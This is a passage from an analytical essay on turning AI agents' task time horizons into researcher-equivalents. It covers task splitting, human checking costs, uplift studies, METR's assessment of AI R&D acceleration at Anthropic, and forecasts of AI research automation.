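| 2 hours | 15 hours | 41% | 64% | 9 hours | 52% | 83% |

The exact length of each piece matters little. With retries and a fixed cost of half an hour, pieces of 5 to 10 hours cost within about 3% of the minimum. If the fixed cost applies once per piece rather than to every attempt, the best lengths for the first two rows become 2.7 and 6.5 hours. If it applies to every attempt, the Weibull with k = 0.6 gives 3.0 and 7.3 hours, so the choice of curve hardly matters either.

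The choice between retries and a fallback matters more. An employer who retries can assign pieces that fail almost half the time, because another attempt costs little. If a human takes over every failure, the employer pays for the whole piece again at $150 an hour, and should cut the work into pieces that succeed about three quarters of the time or more. There is evidence that agents repeat their failures, so the fallback figures are the safer guide. They also justify using the 80% horizon better than its resemblance to ordinary work does, because the best piece is about as long as that horizon when instructions are quick to write.

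Longer horizons strengthen that argument. Faisal cites a horizon of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra. With a 40-hour horizon and a half-hour fixed cost, the best piece length is nearly 13 hours with retries and about 5 hours with one attempt. The success rates at those lengths are 73% and 86%, compared with 58% and 74% at the best lengths for a ten-hour horizon. Quadrupling the horizon less than doubles the best length, and the employer gets the rest of the improvement as a higher success rate.

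Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so making pieces shorter than half an hour gains little, even if instructions cost almost nothing.

### Checks between the pieces

The Effective Altruism Forum analyst who modelled the cost of long tasks reached the opposite conclusion about splitting. If the hazard rate falls during a task, each fresh agent starts at the riskiest stage. The analyst's example is a 160-hour plan given to agents with a 40-hour horizon, whose success rates follow a Weibull curve with k = 0.7. One agent completes the whole plan 16% of the time. If ten agents take 16 hours of work each, any one of them succeeds 69% of the time, but all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time.

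The arithmetic is right for pieces that nobody checks. If a project of length T is divided into n equal pieces, the chance that all of them succeed on the first attempt is

2^(−n^(1−k) · (T/h)^k)

When k is below 1, the factor n^(1−k) grows with the number of pieces, so splitting the task lowers the chance of success. When k = 1, splitting makes no difference.

Checking the work between pieces reverses the result, because the employer repeats only the piece that failed. In the analyst's example, each 16-hour piece takes 1.44 attempts on average, so agents attempt about 230 hours' worth of human work to finish all ten, compared with about 1,000 hours' worth for one agent that keeps retrying the whole plan. The analyst also estimates that dividing an 80-hour task into eight checked pieces cuts its cost from $11,741 to about $5,100, not counting the cost of coordination.

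The running example gives the same answer for a 40-hour project, which a human would do for $6,000. An AI that attempts the whole project at once succeeds 23% of the time, and retries bring the cost to about $3,390. If the project is split into four ten-hour pieces with no checks between them, all four succeed only 6% of the time. With checks, each piece takes two attempts on average and costs $390, or $1,560 for all four. Half an hour of instructions per attempt adds $600, which brings the total to $2,160, well below the cost of attempting the whole project at once.

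Splitting a project into pieces may not lower its chance of success, even if no one checks the pieces. The analyst's argument holds only if the hazard rate falls during each run, and we can't tell from METR's averages whether it does. If each project instead has its own constant hazard rate, the chance of completing all the pieces equals the chance of completing the whole.

Imperfect checks are a more serious problem, because each additional piece is another chance for a reviewer to accept an error. With f = 10% and retries until a result passes, the 40-hour project is free of errors 75% of the time if the agent attempts it whole, 68% if it is split into four pieces and 63% if it is split into thirteen. These figures assume that reviewers are as good at checking 40 hours of work as they are at checking three, which is doubtful, and that later pieces never expose earlier mistakes. If an accepted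 error is expensive, the employer should still pay for a final check of the whole project.

METR objects to splitting its long tasks because they are coherent units that "can't be trivially split into independent pieces". When an agent debugs a complex system, a researcher could still stop it after each repair and check the result. But the researcher can't write the next instructions until they have the last result, and they have to pass on everything the agent has learned so far. A ten-hour slice of such a project may also be harder than one of METR's self-contained ten-hour tasks, because the agent has to understand the earlier work before it can continue.

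In the table's terms, such projects have a large fixed cost and a lower success rate for a given length. If the handover takes two hours and the agent gets one attempt, the best piece to delegate is nine hours long and costs 83% of what a human would charge. If the handover takes more than four and a half hours, no length is worth delegating, and the researcher should either do the work or find a quicker way to hand it over, such as having the agent keep a log that its successor can read.

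## From cost per task to researcher-equivalents

A researcher's year includes short tasks that an AI agent usually finishes and long projects that it usually fails. To work out how many researchers the agent is worth, a manager has to list the hours spent on tasks of each length, choose the cheaper of human and AI for each length, and add up the expected costs. The cost of having humans do everything, divided by this total, is how many times as much research the same budget buys.

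### A researcher's year, task by task

Suppose the researcher in the running example costs $240,000 a year and works 1,600 hours, divided into 240 two-hour tasks, 32 ten-hour tasks, eight 40-hour tasks and three 160-hour projects. This mix is invented, and a real team would take its own mix from its records.

The agent has a ten-hour horizon and follows the logistic curve, and the check catches every error. A second attempt is a third as likely to succeed as the first, which matches the strong correlation in METR's repeated runs of GPT-5. The employer should then allow two attempts at each two-hour and ten-hour task and one at each 40-hour task. The researcher does the 160-hour projects alone because they are longer than the break-even length of 89 hours.

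| Task length | Hours per year | Cost by hand | AI attempts allowed | Cost with AI | Human hours still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 480 | $72,000 | 2 | $21,600 | 127 |
| 10 hours | 320 | $48,000 | 2 | $29,400 | 181 |
| 40 hours | 320 | $48,000 | 1 | $43,200 | 278 |
| 160 hours | 480 | $72,000 | 0 | $72,000 | 480 |
| Total | 1,600 | $240,000 | – | $166,200 | about 1,070 |

The same budget buys 1.44 times as much research as before, and the researcher produces 1.5 times as much per hour. Tokens cost only about $6,200. The researcher spends roughly 140 hours checking results, 450 hours redoing failed tasks and 480 hours on the long projects.

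A common shortcut for estimating researcher-equivalents is to multiply the number of copies of an agent by their speed relative to a human. If the employer runs ten copies, each five times as fast as a human, they count as 50 researcher-equivalents. Keeping all ten busy for 1,600 hours costs $360,000 in tokens, or $7,200 per researcher-equivalent, which makes the human researcher look much more expensive.

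With AI, a team of ten people with the mix of tasks above produces as much as 15 people without it, so the agents add five researcher-equivalents instead of 50. The copies are busy only about a quarter of the time because the team has no hours left to check more results or take over more failures. Keeping all ten copies busy would take 39 researchers. Together they would do the work of 58 researchers, so the agents would add 19 researcher-equivalents.

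Quadrupling the horizon from 10 hours to 40, with costs unchanged, would raise the research the budget buys only from 1.44 to 1.94 times what it would buy without AI. The minimum success rate the employer requires before delegating matters less in this example. With a 10-hour horizon, the budget buys 1.27 times as much research as without AI if the employer delegates only tasks with at least 80% success, 1.40 times as much if the minimum is 50%, and 1.44 times as much if the employer delegates everything above break-even.

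### Output per dollar and per hour of attention

The running example has two effective labor rates. Total cost determines the rate per dollar. The rate per hour of human attention depends on how long people spend checking and redoing the agent's work. The next table gives both rates for ten-hour tasks.

| How the task gets done | Finished hours per $100 | Finished hours per hour of attention |
|---|---|---|
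| Human alone | 0.67 | 1 |
| One AI attempt, then a human | 1.06 | 1.67 |
| AI retries until it succeeds, independent attempts | 2.56 | 5 |
| The same, with free tokens | 3.33 | 5 |

Free tokens raise the rate per dollar but leave the rate per hour of attention at 5. An attempt at a task of length t yields p · t hours of finished work on average, and checking it takes (v/H) · t hours if the reviewer earns the same wage as the person who would do the task. An hour of checking therefore yields at most

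p / (v/H)

hours of finished work. At a 50% success rate and a 10% checking share, this is 5 hours, however cheap compute becomes. An agent that never failed would reach 10. If checking took a quarter of the time needed to do the task, roughly as on GDPval, the limit at 50% success would be 2 hours.

This limit also determines how many agents one person can supervise. A copy that works five times as fast as a human produces five hours' worth of attempts every hour, and checking them takes half an hour. One full-time reviewer can keep up with two copies, so the ten copies in the shortcut calculation would need five reviewers.

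Compute can raise the limit only by changing p or the amount of human checking. A larger token budget may make attempts more successful, and an AI reviewer can reject some results before a person sees them. With the AI check from the earlier example, which misses 45% of errors, the researcher would get 6.8 hours of finished work per hour of checking.

The two rates differ more when research needs paid experiments. In the earlier case where a human must repeat a $500 experiment after the agent fails, the employer gets 1.18 times as much research per dollar but still 1.67 times as much per hour of attention. A company with plenty of money that can't hire enough good researchers may reasonably accept this trade, while a university group with a fixed grant may not.

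Work that nobody delegates reduces the gain further. If a researcher delegates a share s of the work and spends c hours checking for each hour of work the agent finishes, output per researcher rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s · c)

If 70% of the work is delegated and each finished hour takes 0.2 hours to check, the factor is 1/0.44, or about 2.3. This follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the speed of the whole. Here, that part also includes the time spent checking.

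| Share delegated | No checking | 0.1 hours of checking | 0.2 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 | 5 |

These figures assume that the agent eventually finishes every task it receives. In the researcher's year above, the employer also delegates 70% of the hours, but output per hour rises only 1.5-fold because the researcher has to redo so many failed tasks.

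### Thresholds in forecasting models

Forecasters predicting when AI will automate AI research also have to convert an agent's abilities into an amount of labor. The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, does this by extrapolating METR's 80% horizon to the level at which an AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. Nobody knows what that level is, and the model's developers consider a month possible but also wonder whether it could be a hundred years.

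The model then fits a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can automate, which reaches 100% at the chosen horizon. Humans and AI divide the tasks, and extra output on one kind of task hardly makes up for a shortage on another. To reduce the value of parallel work, the model by default takes the square root of total coding labor, so a hundred times as many coders make the work go only ten times as fast. One copy that is ten times as fast is worth much more in this model than ten copies, while the shortcut of multiplying copies by speed treats them as equal.

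Thomas Kwa, who also wrote METR's note on the limits of time horizons, left the time horizon out of the model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa considered the horizon too poorly defined to support the AI Futures Model's forecasts. Changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which determines whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

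Kwa's model has eight parameters instead of 33 and no success threshold. It starts from the share f of AI research tasks that AI has automated. The speed-up in labor is 1/(1 − f), because the model assumes that people work only on the remaining tasks and that the automated ones cause no delay. Kwa estimated that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which implies a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. The model's median date for 99% automation was late 2032, though Kwa put little weight on the exact year, and the forecast predates the evidence from Anthropic described below.

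Such a calculation depends heavily on what counts as "automated". One option is to count a task as automated once the agent's success rate passes a threshold, then apply 1/(1 − f) to the researcher's year. The table compares the result with the full calculation of output per human hour.

| Method | 10-hour horizon | 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least 80% success count as automated | 1.4 | 1.4 |
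| Tasks with at least 50% success count as automated | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Full calculation with retries, checks and fallback | 1.5 | 2.1 |

The 80% threshold gives nearly the same result as the full calculation for the ten-hour horizon, but only because two errors nearly cancel. It leaves out the human time that short tasks still need and the agent's successes on longer tasks. With a 40-hour horizon, its estimate is much too low because it doesn't count the agent's 77% success rate on ten-hour tasks. The 50% threshold gives an estimate that is too high in both cases.

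The formula 1/(1 − f) is correct if f is the share of human hours that AI actually saves, after checks and fallback. In the researcher's year, that share is a third with a ten-hour horizon and 52% with a 40-hour horizon. METR suggests several ways to estimate f, including transcripts of people using coding agents, randomized trials and asking employees how much faster they work. A trial or a good survey would capture the time people spend checking, but a list of tasks the agent can do would not.

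Checking matters most when automation is nearly complete. At f = 0.99, the formula gives a 100-fold speed-up. If people still spent three minutes checking each hour of finished AI work, the speed-up would be about 17-fold.

### Measuring uplift in people

Researchers can avoid this calculation by measuring uplift, METR's term for how much more people achieve when they use AI. The result already includes failed attempts, checks and repairs because they all take up people's time.

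METR tried to do this with randomized trials. In the first, from early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with the follow-up. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. Cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who took part. And when developers ran several agents at once, METR couldn't reliably measure how long they had spent on each task.

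Surveys are easier to run than trials. In one that METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median speedup of three times from AI, but said it had raised the value of their work only by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The gap makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. A researcher-equivalent should measure value rather than speed. People may also misjudge both, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

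METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids two of the problems with the earlier trials. Everyone had AI, so nobody had to agree to work without it, and METR counted only hours of active human work. All participants had to make the same script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) run faster. METR assigned them at random to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours each. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

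The 1.8 is a ratio between two AI models, and the pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model speeds up a person working alone. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. The ratio is closest to the running example's rate per hour of attention, because it leaves out the cost of the models and the GPUs. A clock can measure the task's result, so checking it takes little judgment. Many research tasks are harder to check, and Fable 5 might have less of an advantage on them.

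### Estimating uplift from code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate how much more research each person produced. The analysis reflects Kwa's own views, and others at METR disagree with it.

Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI had not helped with the other half. Kwa started from a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which research output is the product of code and other work, each raised to the power of its share of time. Eight times the code and the same amount of other work then give

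8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83

times the research.

The estimate hardly changes with how easily code and other work can replace each other. If they are strong complements, extra code is worth less, so researchers would spend less time coding. An eightfold rise in output would then require each coding hour to produce about 23 times as much, and uplift would be 2.75. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would spend most of their time coding. The same rise would then require each coding hour to produce only about five times as much, and uplift would be 2.91.

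The quality of the extra code is a bigger source of uncertainty. In METR's first developer trial, the ten people who did tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa divided the eightfold increase by a central figure of 1.83, which gave 4.4, and allowed for AI helping less with important code than with routine code. These adjustments lowered the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also produce code they barely need, such as a tool for drawing diagrams of a project, but AI probably helps with work other than coding. Kwa considered about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone.

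An uplift of 2.5 to 2.8 is within the limits of the running example. A team that delegated 80% of its work and spent 0.2 hours checking each hour's worth of finished work would produce 2.8 times as much per person.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The speed at which an AI company's models improve is a direct measure of its research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers.

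According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

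Once unreleased internal models are included, the chart does not support the view that progress has been steady apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could see it that way.

METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration therefore rests largely on its own judgment. If progress is now twice as fast and the 80% estimate is right, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

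The doubling is also a poor measure of researcher-equivalents. It describes the output of a whole company, which depends on computing power as well as people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The models may therefore have improved less at messier work. Benchmark scores also aren't measured in units of labor, and converting them requires a formula for how labor and computing combine.

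Kwa had used such a formula in July, taking it from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It raises the speed-up in labor to the power of 0.55 and the increase in computing to the power of 0.45. With computing unchanged, doubling the pace of research requires researchers to be 3.5 times as productive. By the same formula, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies an uplift of 1.6 to 7.4.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, gets a higher figure by adding a step. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Training compute has not grown faster than before, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to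 nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

Cotra compares the tenfold figure to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Even if the figure is right, that is different from turning each employee into a team of ten. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar idea, serial labor acceleration, in which AI provides a fourfold acceleration if a company would value it as much as having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without AI. Under the square-root rule in the AI Futures Model, a tenfold acceleration would be worth a hundredfold increase in staff. The same measurement could therefore support a claim of either ten or a hundred researcher-equivalents per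 employee.

A tenfold uplift would also allow only six minutes of human time per hour of finished research, including everything that people still do themselves. In the running example, with a 50% success rate and a 10% checking share, checking alone takes 12 minutes. Anthropic's agents would have to succeed more often, its researchers would have to check much less, or AI would have to speed up the work that people still do. Several of these may be true at once, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

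### What Davidson infers

Tom Davidson studies how AI could speed up its own development. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he treats METR's assessment as strong evidence for earlier full automation of AI research, because AI is already better at research than he had realized and is improving faster. He considers it only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after full automation even if computing power stays the same.

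An intelligence explosion requires a strong feedback loop in which better models provide more research labor, the labor produces more research, and the research produces better models. Davidson updated most on the first link, because a moderate improvement in models seems to have brought a large increase in labor.

The second link matters most for researcher-equivalents. Some economists expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to cancel most of the benefit of extra labor. Davidson thinks the strongest version of this view is ruled out, because progress roughly doubled while computing power grew no faster than before. But a shortage could still appear later, when there is much more AI labor for each GPU. Some better algorithms may also be discoverable only through larger training runs, which no amount of labor could replace.

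This evidence against a computing bottleneck is weaker if progress sped up by only 1.3 times, or if AI caused much less than 80% of the speedup. Davidson notes that some of the recent progress came from improvements that were easier to find, such as those from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

Even without an intelligence explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. Kwa's simpler timelines model shows why a large increase in labor could have such a limited effect. It gives labor an exponent of about 0.1 to 0.35, so a hundred times as much labor with the same computing power would multiply research output by 1.6 to 5.
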